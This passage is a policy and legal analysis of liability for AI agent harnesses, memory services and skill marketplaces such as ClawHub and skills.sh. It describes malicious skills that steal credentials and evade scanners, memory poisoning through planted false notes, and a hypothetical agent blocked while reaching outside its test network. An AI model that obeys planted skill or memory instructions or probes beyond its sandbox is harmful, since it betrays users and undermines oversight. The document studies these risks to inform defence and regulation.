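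LawAI, a research institute, proposes using punitive damages to address risks too large to insure or pay for. When a system causes a small harm that could easily have been a catastrophe, the court would add punitive damages for the larger risk. Both developers and deployers could face these damages. The remedy depends on a small accident happening first, but a harness might cause no trouble until somebody misuses it on a large scale.

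The Cyber Resilience Act requires a risk assessment before a product is sold, but that assessment covers the product's own security. The security-testing company's harness could pass if nobody could tamper with it, even though it can break into almost any system.

Liability can discourage testing. If the company tests its harness and finds a large net gain in hacking ability, the results could become evidence against it after an attack, whereas without a test it can say that it did not know. A claimant could argue that a competent company would have run the test, but would then have to prove what it would have shown, and would probably need a court order to obtain the harness.

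## Memory services and skill marketplaces as keepers of other people's content

LangChain distributes code that its own engineers write, whereas the hosted memory service mostly stores notes that its customers' agents wrote, and skills.sh mostly lists skills that outsiders wrote. Laws on online content generally treat companies that store or list other people's material more leniently than the people who made it, partly because nobody can check a million items before they are published. The memory service and the marketplace can expect the same leniency if they leave the content alone.

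### Where storing turns into writing

Whether a service is an author or a host depends on who composed the text that reaches the agent and who decided that this agent would get it. A memory service that only saves notes and returns them on request neither composes the text nor decides which agent gets it, but many products do more than that.

| Service | Who composed the text | Who decided the agent would get it | Closer to |
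|---|---|---|---|
| Memory service that ranks notes | The customer's agent | The customer's harness, helped by the ranking | Host |
| Memory service that summarises notes | The service's software | The customer's harness, helped by the ranking | Author of the summaries |
| Memory service that pools lessons across customers | The service's software | The service | Author |
| Marketplace that recommends skills | The publisher | The user, influenced by the list | Host |
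| Marketplace that installs skills automatically | The publisher | The marketplace | Supplier of software |

Summarising can change the meaning of a note. For example, an agent might record that old backups on the second disk can be deleted once the copy to the cloud has finished. The memory service shortens this to "old backups on the second disk can be deleted", an instruction no customer wrote, and the next week the agent deletes them before the copy has finished.

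A memory service goes further if it pools content from different customers. *Dynamic Agent Skills* (Li, 2026) describes SkillClaw, a research system that uses many OpenClaw users' interactions to improve a shared set of skills. Suppose the memory service did something similar for forty security firms, each of which had worked out part of how to defeat the same firewall. No customer's store would contain the complete method until the service combined the parts. The service would then have written a skill, whatever it called the result, and that skill could be capability-bearing even if none of the forty stores was.

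A marketplace that ranks skills by popularity hasn't written them, but its ranking can strongly influence which ones users install. Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* reports that a family of malicious skills reached eighth place on the skills.sh trending list in July 2026. Users still chose to install them. If the marketplace had pushed the skills onto users' machines, it would have made that choice itself, and it would be hard to call it a host.

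Skills can be listed without their publishers asking. *Context Matters* (Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) found that skills.sh added a skill when someone installed it using the site's command-line tool with usage reporting switched on. The skill itself stayed on GitHub, so skills.sh, unlike ClawHub, was closer to an index than a host.

### How many public skills harm their users?

Estimates of the share of skills that are unsafe range from a fraction of 1% to nearly half, mostly because researchers counted different things. Yi Liu was a lead author of two early studies, *Agent Skills in the Wild* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) and *Do Not Mention This to the User* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026). Holzbauer and colleagues then examined how many of the skills that scanners flag are actually malicious.

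| Study | Sample | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu, Wang and colleagues | 31,132 skills from two registries, December 2025 | Pattern matching, then a language model's judgement | 26.1% had at least one vulnerability |
| Liu, Chen and colleagues | 98,380 skills from the same two registries, January 2026 | Pattern matching, then running 4,287 suspects in isolation | 157 were malicious (0.16%) |
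| Holzbauer and colleagues | 238,180 skills from three marketplaces and GitHub, early 2026 | Comparing 2,887 flagged cases with the project around each skill | 15 stayed suspicious (0.52% of those checked) |

The 26.1% covers everything Liu, Wang and colleagues called a "vulnerability", which included deliberate theft, careless code and patterns that could cause harm, such as overly broad access to files. Most of these skills were not malware, as only 5.2% of all skills had patterns that strongly suggested malicious intent. In a test on 200 skills that two researchers had labelled by hand, 86.7% of the skills the method flagged were vulnerable, and it found 82.5% of all the vulnerable skills.

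Liu, Chen and colleagues required much stronger evidence. They ran each skill they tested several times in an isolated machine containing fake passwords and watched what it did. Two researchers reviewed by hand the 762 skills that behaved suspiciously and confirmed 157, of which 54.1% came from a single publisher. The true total is probably higher than 157, because the team never ran skills that matched no pattern and stopped each run after 60 seconds, so a skill that waited longer to act would have passed.

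Holzbauer and colleagues started with the marketplaces' own scanners, which marked 46.8% of skills on ClawHub as suspicious but only 6% on SkillsDirectory. On skills.sh, five scanners had examined the same 27,111 skills. At least one scanner flagged 8,402 of them, but only 33 were flagged by all five. Many of the flags looked like false alarms once the team read the surrounding project. For example, a skill that reads login details looks alarming on its own, but this is ordinary in a project for managing cloud servers.

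Their result is good evidence that scanners flag too many skills, but it doesn't show that public skills are safe. The 0.52% is a share of a flagged sample, and the check left out ClawHub, whose skills lack a GitHub project to compare with. The check would also pass a malicious skill that closely matches its project. According to Zenity Labs, the attacker behind the July campaign copied a real project's entire source code, left the skills clean for several days while they gathered installs, and then altered the setup instructions.

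Deliberately malicious skills therefore probably made up well under 1% of the registries that Liu, Chen and colleagues studied, while careless ones were common. Even a small share can do a lot of damage. The site's counter recorded more than 1.7 million installs of the July family, although that figure includes repeat installs and nobody knows how many people were affected.

### ClawHavoc and what ClawHub changed

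ClawHub had a much worse start than those registries. Underhill (2026), in *Hundreds of Malicious Skills Found in OpenClaw’s ClawHub*, reported on February 3 that the firm Koi Security had audited all 2,857 of its skills and found 341 malicious ones (12%), 335 of them from a single campaign now called ClawHavoc. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that two days later the count had reached at least 1,184 malicious skills from twelve publisher accounts, one of which had uploaded 677. The attackers gave their skills names close to those of popular ones, inflated the download counts and stole passwords and keys from people who installed them.

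OpenClaw announced its response the same month (The Hacker News, 2026). ClawHub began sending every new skill to the malware-scanning service VirusTotal, where a language model reads the skill's instructions and scripts. According to OpenClaw, ClawHub automatically approves skills with a benign verdict, adds a warning to suspicious ones and blocks downloads of malicious ones. It also rescans all active skills daily. OpenClaw admitted that the scan was "not a silver bullet" and could miss harmful instructions written in ordinary language.

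This was a real improvement on publishing with no scan, but later tests justify the caution. *MalSkillBench* (2026), a benchmark with 3,944 malicious skills and 4,000 benign ones, compared VirusTotal with other scanners. VirusTotal raised four false alarms but caught only 21.6% of the malicious skills.

*After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) examined the 65,175 skills on ClawHub in June, when the registry was running three scanners. The scanners disagreed on 38% of the skills that all three had checked. Two reviewers judged 180 skills, sampled from a pool of 276, without seeing the scanners' verdicts. When the results are weighted to that pool, the best scanner caught 61% of the skills that the reviewers thought needed human review, a broader category than malicious skills, and VirusTotal caught 25%. Few people seem to be doing that review, since 78% of ClawHub's listings had neither a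 star nor a comment.

ClawHub has since added more enforcement, both human and automatic. OpenClaw's *Moderation and Account Safety* describes user reports, temporary holds, appeals, and daily checks that can lead to a publisher's ban. It also states that ClawHub does not maintain or patch other people's skills, which is how a host would describe itself.

Vercel and GitHub took down the July skills within twelve hours of Zenity Labs' report, but Li and colleagues point out that the skill format has no way to recall copies users have already installed. On November 29, ThreatRoundup's *Fake ‘Improved’ Claude Skills Are Planting a Windows Trojan* (2026) reported another malicious skill on skills.sh, shown beside three security audits, all of which it had passed.

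### Skills that give their user a dangerous ability

All of these studies examine whether a skill harms the person who installs it. A skill can be safe for that person and still make their agent much better at breaking into other people's networks.

The existing figures don't separate the two risks. Liu, Wang and colleagues classed 89 of 1,218 sampled skills as security-testing tools, and their method flagged 67.4% of them, since such tools have to handle passwords and probe systems. They acknowledge that these skills are "dangerous by design" and that the method can't tell a legitimate tool from malware. Holzbauer and colleagues, by contrast, left security tools out of their suspicious group. Neither team tested how much the tools improved an agent's hacking, because neither study was meant to.

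ClawHub's rules do cover this second risk. OpenClaw's *Acceptable Usage* bans skills mainly for unauthorised access, fraud or covert surveillance, and permits defensive security tools intended for authorised work. The same skill can fall into either category. *ClawHub Security Signals* (2026) describes a group of skills between the benign and the clearly malicious whose acceptability depends on who wrote them, what they disclose and how much authority the agent has. A registry can check the author and the disclosures, but it has little information about who will install a network-testing skill or whose network they will use it on.

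Nobody appears to have measured how many public skills raise a model's performance on a dangerous task above what the best free alternative allows. The experiments described earlier show that skills can improve performance a lot, but agents wrote those skills for one video game. The 26.1% and 157 figures are not evidence on this question either way.

A marketplace could gather some evidence by running an agent with and without a skill. At an assumed $2 a run, twenty runs each way would cost $80 a skill. Xiong and Zhang found that the top 1% of ClawHub's skills, about 650 of them, accounted for 21% of downloads, and testing all of these would cost about $52,000. It would make more sense to choose skills by subject than by popularity, starting with those for attacking networks, because one capable attacker with an obscure skill may be enough to cause harm.

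### Notice and action under the Digital Services Act

The main EU law on hosts is the Digital Services Act of 2022. Lawmakers tend to write rules like it with social media in mind, and Vollmer (2021), in *GitHub's developer-first approach to content moderation*, complained that such rules often apply to code-sharing sites too. Vollmer worked for GitHub, which had an interest in lighter rules, but the observation fits skill marketplaces well.

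Under Article 6, a host isn't liable for illegal material that a user stored if the host doesn't know about it, and if it acts quickly to remove or block the material once it does. Article 16 sets out how a host can acquire that knowledge:

1. Anyone can send the host an electronic notice that gives the exact location of the material and explains why it is illegal.
2. If a careful host could see from the notice that the material is illegal, without a detailed legal examination, the host now knows about it.
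3. The host has to decide promptly and fairly what to do, and tell the sender.

Article 17 normally requires a host that removes material to give the uploader a statement of reasons. Article 8 rules out any general duty to monitor, and under Article 7 a host doesn't lose its protection merely by looking for illegal material in good faith. ClawHub can therefore scan skills without becoming responsible for every illegal one it misses.

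ClawHub's procedures come fairly close to these steps. But only signed-in users can use its report button, and the Act requires a channel open to everyone. A victim without an account would need another route, such as OpenClaw's security email address. The foundation could argue that a free, donation-funded registry isn't the kind of paid online service the Act covers. That argument looks risky because the European Commission has applied the Act's strictest tier to Wikipedia.

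It is unclear whether skills.sh hosts anything, because GitHub stores the skill and skills.sh stores a listing. The exemption protects information that a user provides and asks the service to store. A listing that appears because a third person installed the skill does not clearly fit that description. Vercel would still be wise to treat notices as if the rules applied, as it more or less did when it removed the malicious skills in August. The exemption does not protect skills that Vercel writes itself.

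Older rulings of the EU's Court of Justice help with the hard cases. In *L'Oréal v eBay* (2011), the court held that a marketplace could lose its protection by taking an active role, such as by promoting particular offers or improving their presentation. In *YouTube and Cyando* (2021), it held that automatic indexing and recommendations do not by themselves remove that protection. Both rulings applied an earlier directive whose rule the Act largely kept. A popularity list should therefore be safe, but a hand-picked page of "recommended security skills" is less safe, and a pooled lesson is not a user's material at all.

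Notice and action works much better against skills that steal from their users than against skills that help users attack others. Malware is illegal almost everywhere, but the EU's 2013 directive on attacks against computer systems targets people who distribute hacking tools with the intent that they be used for a crime, so an honestly described testing tool is generally legal. Even if someone sent ClawHub a notice proving that a skill doubles a model's success at network attacks, ClawHub would have no duty under the Act to remove it.

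A memory service is also a host, so it needs a channel for notices. Hardly anyone will use the channel, because outsiders can't see the notes. The Act's further duties for online platforms, including a formal complaints system, apply only to services that spread material to the public, and most small companies are exempt.

### Section 230 and software

Under Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, American courts may not treat an online service as the publisher of information that somebody else provided. Unlike the EU exemption, this protection generally still applies to a marketplace that ignores a warning about the content. It doesn't cover federal crimes or material that the service helped to create.

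The word "information" is hard to apply to a skill. Suppose a freelancer installs a fake accounting skill from a marketplace, and it steals $40,000 in cryptocurrency. The marketplace would argue that it merely published a stranger's text. The freelancer would answer that the skill, unlike a bad review on a website, ran on a computer and emptied an account.

Current authority favors the marketplace in this argument. In *Diep v. Apple* (2024), people had downloaded a fake wallet app from Apple's store and lost their cryptocurrency. The Ninth Circuit held that Section 230 barred claims that Apple should have screened out the app. The ruling is unpublished, so it doesn't bind later courts, but it shows that judges will apply the statute to software that acts.

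Some claims against a marketplace can avoid Section 230. The Ninth Circuit did not apply it to claims about Apple's own assurances that its store was safe, though those claims failed for another reason. A marketplace that puts a "pass" beside a malicious skill has made its own assurance, unless it can attribute the verdict to an outside scanner. A plaintiff can also treat the marketplace as a seller. In *Bolger v. Amazon* (2020), a California appeals court allowed a product liability claim over an exploding laptop battery from a third-party seller, because the claim depended on Amazon's role in the sale and not on what it had published. That reasoning fits a marketplace that takes payment for skills or installs them itself much better than it fits a free directory.

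Courts also disagree about recommendations. The Second Circuit protected a site's algorithmic suggestions in *Force v. Facebook* (2019), but the Third Circuit treated TikTok's as the company's own speech in *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024). A trending list built from install counts is probably safer than a feed that picks skills for each user, but a marketplace can't count on that in every court.

Section 230 could cover notes that the memory service returns unchanged. It is much less likely to cover the shortened note about the backups, because the service's software wrote the words that caused the loss.

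### Personal data in a memory store

An agent that works with people soon stores facts about them. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) divides responsibility between a controller, who decides why and how to use personal data, and a processor, who handles the data on the controller's behalf. An employer that connects a recruiting agent to a memory service is normally the controller, and the service is its processor.

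Article 28 requires a contract between the controller and the processor, and generally limits the processor to the controller's documented instructions. Those instructions can cover storing, ranking and summarising notes, but usually won't cover pooling lessons for the benefit of other customers. A processor that decides the purposes for itself counts as a controller for that use, and needs its own legal basis and has to inform the people concerned. Removing names first helps only if nobody can work out who the lesson is about, and the customer has to permit the removal because it is itself a use of the data.

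European law discourages memory services that handle personal data from using the design most likely to build up capability from many customers' work. This effect is accidental, because the GDPR does not address how dangerous a pooled lesson is. A pooled lesson about a firewall, for example, contains no personal data once the service has removed the names.

### Tampering with stored memory

Memory also lets an attack last beyond a single session. If a malicious skill or web page gets an agent to save a false note, for example that the owner has approved a supplier's new bank account, the harness may add that note to prompts for months. Uninstalling the skill does not delete the note.

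Li and colleagues recommend checking memory and configuration files for unauthorised changes, and asking the user before anything alters the configuration. Those measures suit files that rarely change, but an ordinary memory store changes after every session, so a change is little evidence of tampering. A hosted service could more usefully record which session and source produced each note, which would let a customer delete everything that came from a bad web page. Pooling notes across customers makes tampering worse, because a false note from one customer could end up in the lessons that every other customer receives.

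Tampering with notes that contain personal data can also be a data breach under the GDPR, whose definition includes unlawful alteration. A memory service that discovers such a breach must tell the customer without undue delay. The customer then normally has 72 hours to notify the regulator, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk.

### What a memory service could find out

Encryption often does not prevent a memory service from noticing that a customer's notes are making an agent dangerously good at something. Many services encrypt stored data but hold the keys, so their software can read it. Even if the customer holds the keys, the software generally needs readable text when it selects, summarises or searches notes. A customer could encrypt everything before sending it, but the service could then do little more than store it, unless it used specialised methods for searching encrypted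 data.

Confidentiality is the bigger obstacle. A security firm's notes describe the weaknesses of its clients' networks, and the firm will probably want a contract that stops the service's staff from reading them. The service would still see how many notes each customer has, how fast the store grows and how often the agent retrieves from it, but it couldn't tell from those figures whether the notes were about firewalls or invoices.

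With permission to analyse the text automatically, the service could learn much more, because the harness sends it a record of every session. Suppose those records show an agent getting into 12% of its test networks in January and 31% in December. The memory might explain the rise, but so might easier targets or a better model that the customer switched to in June. To isolate the memory's effect, somebody has to run the same model on the same networks with the memory on and then off. Only the customer can arrange this test, although the service could make it easy by providing a switch.

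The service also can't freely pass on what it learns. In the United States, the Stored Communications Act probably stops it from giving the contents of a customer's notes to the upstream developer without consent. It may disclose them to the government if it believes in good faith that there is an emergency involving a danger of death or serious injury. In the EU, Article 18 of the Digital Services Act requires a host to alert the authorities if it becomes aware of information suggesting a crime that threatens someone's life or safety. Notes showing only that an agent has become very good at authorised break-ins would not meet either test.

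## What the author of a capability-bearing harness would owe

A company can discover that its harness makes a model far better at breaking into networks and have no legal duty to tell anyone until something goes wrong. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) examines whether lawmakers should change that, with the EU and UK in mind. Its definition of a downstream developer includes people who add software around a model, so it covers harness builders, although many of its examples concern fine-tuning.

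### The argument in five premises

The case for a duty on builders needs all of these to be true:

1. Some harnesses materially raise a model's dangerous abilities beyond what its developer tested.
2. The people who write those harnesses know this or could find out.
3. They can do something about it.
4. The upstream developer can't do it as well.
5. The benefit exceeds the cost to a large and varied group of builders, including volunteers.

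There is little direct evidence that such harnesses exist. Nobody appears to have published a controlled test in which a private harness beat the best free one at a dangerous task, and on ordinary programming the best harness scores less than 3 points above the second best. Williams and colleagues call verifiable cases of harm from downstream developers "surprisingly scarce".

However, average results on routine tasks are a poor guide to hard tasks, where memory, skills and tools have made large differences. Only a few harnesses need to make such a difference for the premise to hold. Williams and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Davidson and others of ways to improve a finished model, such as better prompts, tools and scaffolding. Most of the methods improved benchmark scores by more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have. But some of the methods involved further training,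 and the study didn't compare them with today's free harnesses. The premise is plausible but unproven, so it is a better reason to require testing than to impose restrictions.

Most volunteers can't find out what their harnesses add. Someone who writes a skill over a weekend has no test networks or budget, and Williams and colleagues point out that downstream developers often know little about how the underlying model works. But a company that sells automated hacking can find out, because it has to measure how often its product works anyway. It would only need to run the best free harness on the same targets for comparison.

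A builder's power to act on what it learns varies even more. It can't retrain a rented model or recall a file that strangers have downloaded, and a determined attacker will delete any safeguard in open code. But it does choose the default settings, its customers, what to log and when to release. A vendor that runs the harness on its own servers can block a customer within minutes, whereas a builder that publishes the code has most of its influence beforehand.

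The upstream developer has more money and expertise than nearly any builder, and a rule for a handful of developers is much easier to enforce than a rule for thousands of builders. These are good reasons to leave most duties with the developer. But the developer's tests can miss private harnesses, and the developer can't monitor an open-weight model on somebody else's machine. The builder's advantage over the developer is mostly information, so a duty to share information is easier to defend than a duty to duplicate the developer's safeguards.

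A general duty fails because of its cost. Williams and colleagues report that Microsoft's service for building on OpenAI's models grew from about 1,000 organisations to more than 18,000 during 2023. They worry that compliance costs would fall hardest on small companies, some of which would leave the market while others ignored the law. Volunteers can simply stop building. If there are 20,000 builders and a thorough test of dangerous capabilities costs $60,000, testing everyone would cost $1.2 billion, most of it spent confirming that products such as customer-service agents lack those capabilities. If 100 of the builders make software for dangerous work, testing only those would cost $6 million. The last premise can therefore hold for a narrow duty, provided that someone can identify those 100 builders in advance.

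### Regulating builders, developers or neither

Williams and colleagues compare three approaches, which governments can combine. One is to regulate downstream developers directly. A regulator could then act against a risky modification without waiting for the upstream developer, and could learn from even a simple register who was building what. The drawbacks are that there are many downstream developers and that they may not be able to find and fix the risks they create.

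Another option is to make upstream developers responsible for other people's modifications. They would have to test for them, leave a safety margin, vet customers, monitor use and cut off offenders. Large developers say they already do much of this. But the regulator would have no way to act against a builder that got around these measures, and most of them are impractical for open-weight models. A developer that could be punished for other people's software might also forbid useful modifications or keep far more of its customers' data.

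Governments could also leave regulation unchanged and either clarify how tort law applies or publish voluntary guidance. Tort law can cover risks that nobody thought to write a rule about, but it works slowly and only after somebody is hurt. Guidance is easy to produce and revise, but it is also easy to ignore.

Williams and colleagues recommend publishing guidance at once and making any regulation of upstream developers cover modifications made by others. They would add duties for a small group of downstream developers if that group could still raise risk to an unacceptable level. Meanwhile, they want governments to monitor harm from foundation models and investigate whether a modified model caused it.

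That order makes sense for harms that are common and limited. It makes less sense for an attack on the scale of the one on electricity suppliers, because the first clear evidence might be the catastrophe itself. A government that waits for evidence also needs a way to receive it. At present, investigators might learn which model an attacker used and never hear about the harness, so the government may have to impose a light duty to report incidents before it decides on heavier duties.

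### Picking out the hundred

Williams and colleagues say a good criterion tracks risk, is easy to measure, is hard to game and doesn't apply to too many people. Every candidate they list fails at least one of these tests. The middle column below applies some of their candidates to the security-testing company.

| Criterion | Would it pick out the security-testing company? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
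| Builder's revenue or staff | Only if the company is large | Size is a poor guide to risk |
| Computing power used for the modification | No, because it trains nothing | Misses cheap changes that raise risk |
| Changes to the model's safety features | No, if the developer itself relaxed them | Doesn't capture the extent of the change |
| Improvement in capability | Yes | Someone has to build and test the harness first |
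| Rise in the cost of running the model | Probably, if it makes many attempts per target | Any threshold would be somewhat arbitrary |
| No upstream monitoring or safeguards | Only with an open-weight model | Could penalise open models unfairly |

The European Commission's guidelines on modified models use computing power as the criterion, so they do not cover harnesses at all. Improvement in capability is the criterion that matches the concern, but it also takes the most work to apply.

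Williams and colleagues sketch a test that combines several criteria. When the original model is already regulated, a downstream developer would have duties if it had knowingly made significant changes to the model's safeguards, or had other reasons to believe that its modification could create unacceptable risk. Such reasons might include a warning from the upstream developer, heavy use of computing power, or a marked improvement on tasks used in high-risk fields. A developer that met the test would have to register and then show either that its modification did not raise risk to an unacceptable level or that it had dealt with the risk.

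For harnesses, this test has two gaps. First, its first step would exclude a harness that gives a weak, unregulated model some of the abilities of a strong one, although Williams and colleagues acknowledge elsewhere that a less advanced model could become unacceptably dangerous after modification. Second, a duty that depends on what a builder has reason to believe gives the builder an incentive not to investigate.

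Giving the duty to test and the duties that follow it separate triggers would mostly close the second gap. The duty to test could depend on something anyone can check, such as whether the builder designed or advertised the software for attacking computer systems. The later duties could depend on the test result. A company could still avoid these duties by describing a hacking harness as a general assistant, but it would lose customers who wanted a hacking harness.

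### The comparison with aircraft

Williams and colleagues look for precedents in several industries, including aviation, where regulators have long dealt with companies that modify other companies' products. In the US and the EU, an aircraft design needs a type certificate before commercial use. A company that wants to change a certified aircraft, such as by adding winglets to save fuel, needs a supplemental type certificate. It has to test and document how the change affects the whole aircraft, since a sound part can still make a plane unsafe. Minor changes face lighter requirements, and a fundamental redesign may need a new type certificate.

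The useful lesson is to test the harness and model together, since what a harness adds depends on the model. Scaling scrutiny to the size of the change also applies well to harnesses.

The rest of the comparison does not hold. A supplemental certificate adds to an approved design, but California, New York and Illinois require reports about frontier models, not approval before release, so there is no certificate to supplement. Winglets go on a few known types of aircraft that fly for decades, while the same harness runs on many models, including ones released after its author last changed the code. Ten models and monthly updates would mean 120 combinations of harness and model a year. A private copy of a program is also easier to hide than an aircraft.

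A deeper difference is that aviation regulators test whether the modified plane will work properly, whereas the security-testing company's harness is dangerous because it works properly. Certifying the harness as reliable would advertise it to people who want to misuse it.

### What governments already ask of agent builders

Official guidance for people who build agents grew quickly in 2026, all of it voluntary and most of it about security. In February the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched a programme on agents' security, identity and ability to work together, according to SiliconANGLE's *NIST launches AI Agent Standards Initiative as autonomous AI moves into production* (2026). The law firm Pillsbury describes a related NIST concept paper on how agents should identify themselves and prove what they are authorized to do. On November 9, NIST (2026) published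 a draft catalogue of attacks on agentic systems and ways to limit them. Its intended readers include the systems' designers and developers, and it is open for comment until December 18.

The most relevant American document is NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). "Super intelligence" is the agencies' term for advanced AI, and they define an agent as at least one model plus the scaffolding software that gives it tools. The guidance is mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision, which would include the security-testing company when it tests its own harness. Among other things, the company should restrict the agent's network access to an approved list, be able to stop the agent quickly, and give outsiders a way to report incidents. Later practices cover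 coordinating with affected parties, notifying the government and sharing information publicly.

NIST, NSA and CISA define a control incident as an event in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take and that compromise its operator's controls. An event doesn't count if an attacker gave the instructions, so the definition would exclude the weekend attack, in which the agent did what an intruder with a stolen login asked.

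Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) describes the division of roles in more detail. The January version of its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) lists companies that provide agent platforms and tools as separate links in the supply chain, but the organisation that deploys an agent remains accountable for the agent's actions. IMDA advises that organisation to settle responsibilities by contract and to look for products with narrow API keys and logs of tool calls, so builders may lose sales if their products lack those features. IMDA published version 1.5 in May, and Baker McKenzie (2026) reports that it distinguishes the responsibilities of platform providers from those of system providers and app developers.

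IMDA's case study of one of the five example builders, *Responsible Deployment of OpenClaw* (2026), counts more than 400 reported vulnerabilities by late April, over 100 of them rated high and more than 10 critical. Unless the user turns on sandboxing, the agent can read any file that the user can, including stored passwords and keys. By default, its logs go to a temporary folder that the computer empties at every restart. IMDA tells users to tighten the settings, move the logs and keep OpenClaw away from critical systems, but it asks nothing of the project that chose the settings.

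In industry, the Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF) advises companies to record what each agent is for and what it can reach, give it only the credentials it needs, keep protected logs, and review its legal risk after any change to the model, tools or instructions. Like most of the government guidance, this advice addresses agents that make mistakes or fall under an attacker's control. An agent that becomes extremely good at a dangerous job, for a user who wants it done, is a different problem. Williams and colleagues come closer to addressing it. Under their proposed guidance, a downstream developer that suspected it had raised a model's risk would assess the modified model, perhaps with the upstream developer, and release it only if it could reduce the risk to an acceptable level.

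### Six possible duties, from light to heavy

| Duty | What would trigger it | Who could perform it | How to check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document the harness | Offering it to other people | Anyone, including volunteers | Compare the document with a running copy |
| Set secure defaults | Releasing software that can run commands or change data | Whoever writes the default settings | Install a fresh copy and attempt a forbidden action |
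| Notify the upstream developer | Test results showing a large jump in a dangerous ability | A builder that has run the tests | Inspect the test records and the notice |
| Report incidents | Learning that the harness took part in serious harm or a near miss | Builders with logs or regular contact with users | Compare reports from victims, users and the upstream developer |
| Test for dangerous capabilities | Designing or advertising the software for dangerous work, or a specific warning | Companies with skilled staff and safe test systems | Have an auditor rerun a sample |
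| Restrict access | A confirmed net gain that existing safeguards don't cover | A vendor or host; an open-source author only before release | Inspect customer records and attempt a purchase under a false name |

Documentation could be a page listing the tools, the default permissions, the models the author tried and the known failures. It would take an afternoon to write and would help an upstream developer reproduce the harness in its own tests. A hacking harness's author could fairly object that publishing its methods would also help imitators, but could share them with the developer in confidence.

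OpenClaw shows the value of secure defaults. The project could move its logs to a permanent folder once, instead of leaving every user to do it. Secure defaults prevent accidents and make some hijackings harder, but they do almost nothing to stop a user who intends harm, because that user will change them.

A duty to notify needs a measurable threshold, and a workable one might be a net gain of at least 10 percentage points on a recognised dangerous task, or repeated success on a task that the best free harness always fails. A doubled success rate would be a poor threshold, since a rise from one success to two in 300 attempts is probably luck.

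Incident reporting needs a wider definition of an incident than the one from NIST, NSA and CISA, so that it includes attacks a person ordered. Their idea of a near miss is worth keeping, because a blocked attempt can reveal a weakness before it harms anyone. A builder can report only what it learns. The OpenClaw Foundation receives no transcripts, so it would mostly pass on what users told it.

Compulsory testing is expensive and, as the break-in at Hugging Face showed, somewhat dangerous. Few builders could safely test for hacking capabilities. Hardly any could safely test for biological weapons capabilities, and a government laboratory would be a better place for those tests.

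Restricting access has the most determined opponents. Waisman and de Moor (2026), writing for XBOW in *GPT-5.5*, reject releases limited to a small group of approved partners. They argue that others soon rediscover or leak what these limits protect, and that the limits exclude regional hospitals and small firms, which need good tools most. They would open access to any registered company whose identity the seller has checked, and keep enough records to trace abuse. XBOW profits from wide access to hacking models, but the point about rediscovery is sound, since a harness's net gain disappears once an equally good one is freely available. Their alternative is also a restriction, and resembles the EU rules on explosive ingredients that Williams and colleagues describe, which require sellers to verify a buyer's purpose and report suspicious purchases.

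### The duties applied to the five builders

| Builder | Documentation and defaults | Notices and reports | Testing and restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangChain | Both, for its libraries and for Deep Agents | Incidents on its own platform | Only for a product made for dangerous work |
| OpenClaw | Both; safer defaults would help most | Incidents that users report to it | No testing without a specific warning; can't restrict copies |
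| Hosted memory service | How it selects notes; no pooling across customers unless they agree | Incidents it learns of; customers should report jumps in capability | A switch that lets customers test with memory off |
| skills.sh | Author and permissions on every listing | Harmful skills that users report | Test a few skills made for attacks; remove listings if necessary |
| Security-testing company | Both | Both | Both |

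Four of the five would have little to do beyond good engineering. In the table, a company's duties also vary by product, so LangChain would owe more for a ready-made agent that attacks networks than for the library underneath it.

The duty to test and notify has to fall on whoever has control and knowledge, as the memory service example shows. If a customer's notes make an agent much better at defeating firewalls, the customer is the one that can test for it. The duty would naturally fall on the service only if it pooled customers' notes into lessons of its own.

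### A harness that doubles a model's success

Suppose the security-testing company finishes a new harness and compares it with the best free one. Both use the same rented model, with a limit of $20 a run, and get five attempts at each of 60 programs with known flaws. Neither harness's developers used these programs during development.

The free harness exploits the program in 63 of 300 attempts (21%) and the new one in 126 (42%). In each of the five passes through the 60 programs, the free harness succeeds on 12 to 14 programs and the new one on 24 to 27, so the gain is much larger than the variation between runs. A test on 60 programs isn't enough to determine exactly how large the gain would be on other software.

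The company then raises the limit to $80. The free harness reaches 27% and the new one 45%. The gap narrows only from 21 points to 18, so the new harness adds mostly ability and only a little speed. The two rounds cost up to $60,000 in model use (600 runs at $20 and 600 at $80), plus staff time.

This result would trigger a notice from the company to the upstream developer, containing the model version, the list of programs, the scores, the budgets and a summary of how the harness works, without the source code. The developer had measured a 24% success rate on its own tests and added a margin of 10 percentage points. The total, 34%, was below the 40% at which it would have applied stricter safeguards. It now asks the company to run the new harness on those tests, and the score is 41%, which shows that the margin was too small. The developer can tighten the safeguards for ordinary accounts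 and watch for similar traffic, while leaving the company, which it has already vetted, with the access it needs.

In one run, the agent tried to reach an address outside the test network, and the company's gateway blocked it. Nobody was hurt and no control failed, but the company should record and report this as a near miss.

The company also has to decide who gets the product. It runs the harness on its own servers, so it can require clients to prove they own the targets, and it can enforce the list of targets in code the agent can't change. It asks clients to log in with a physical security key, which would have made the weekend attack with a stolen password much harder. It keeps a year of logs. A few clients object and leave, which is a real loss for the company.

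Six months later, somebody releases a free harness that scores 39% on the same 60 programs at the $20 limit, which reduces the company's net gain to 3 points. The company's identity checks may still be worth keeping for other reasons, but its special duty to restrict access should lapse with the gain that justified it. The upstream developer's problem is now worse, because anyone can do what only the company's clients could do before.

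The company could reasonably resist sending the notice. The developer may sell a competing product and could copy the company's methods or cut off its access, and a victim's lawyer might use the test results in court. Lawmakers could address the first concern by letting the company report to a government body instead and forbidding the developer to use a notice commercially. Protecting the company in court is harder, because doing so takes evidence away from people who have been harmed. One compromise would be to not penalise the company merely for testing and reporting, but to hold it liable if it found a serious danger and did nothing.

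### The same harness as open source

Suppose instead that three volunteers wrote the same harness and want to publish it. The measured gain is still 21 points, but after publication anyone can get it, including small firms that could not afford the company's licence and criminals the company would have turned away. The volunteers have no customers to vet, no logs and no way to stop a run.

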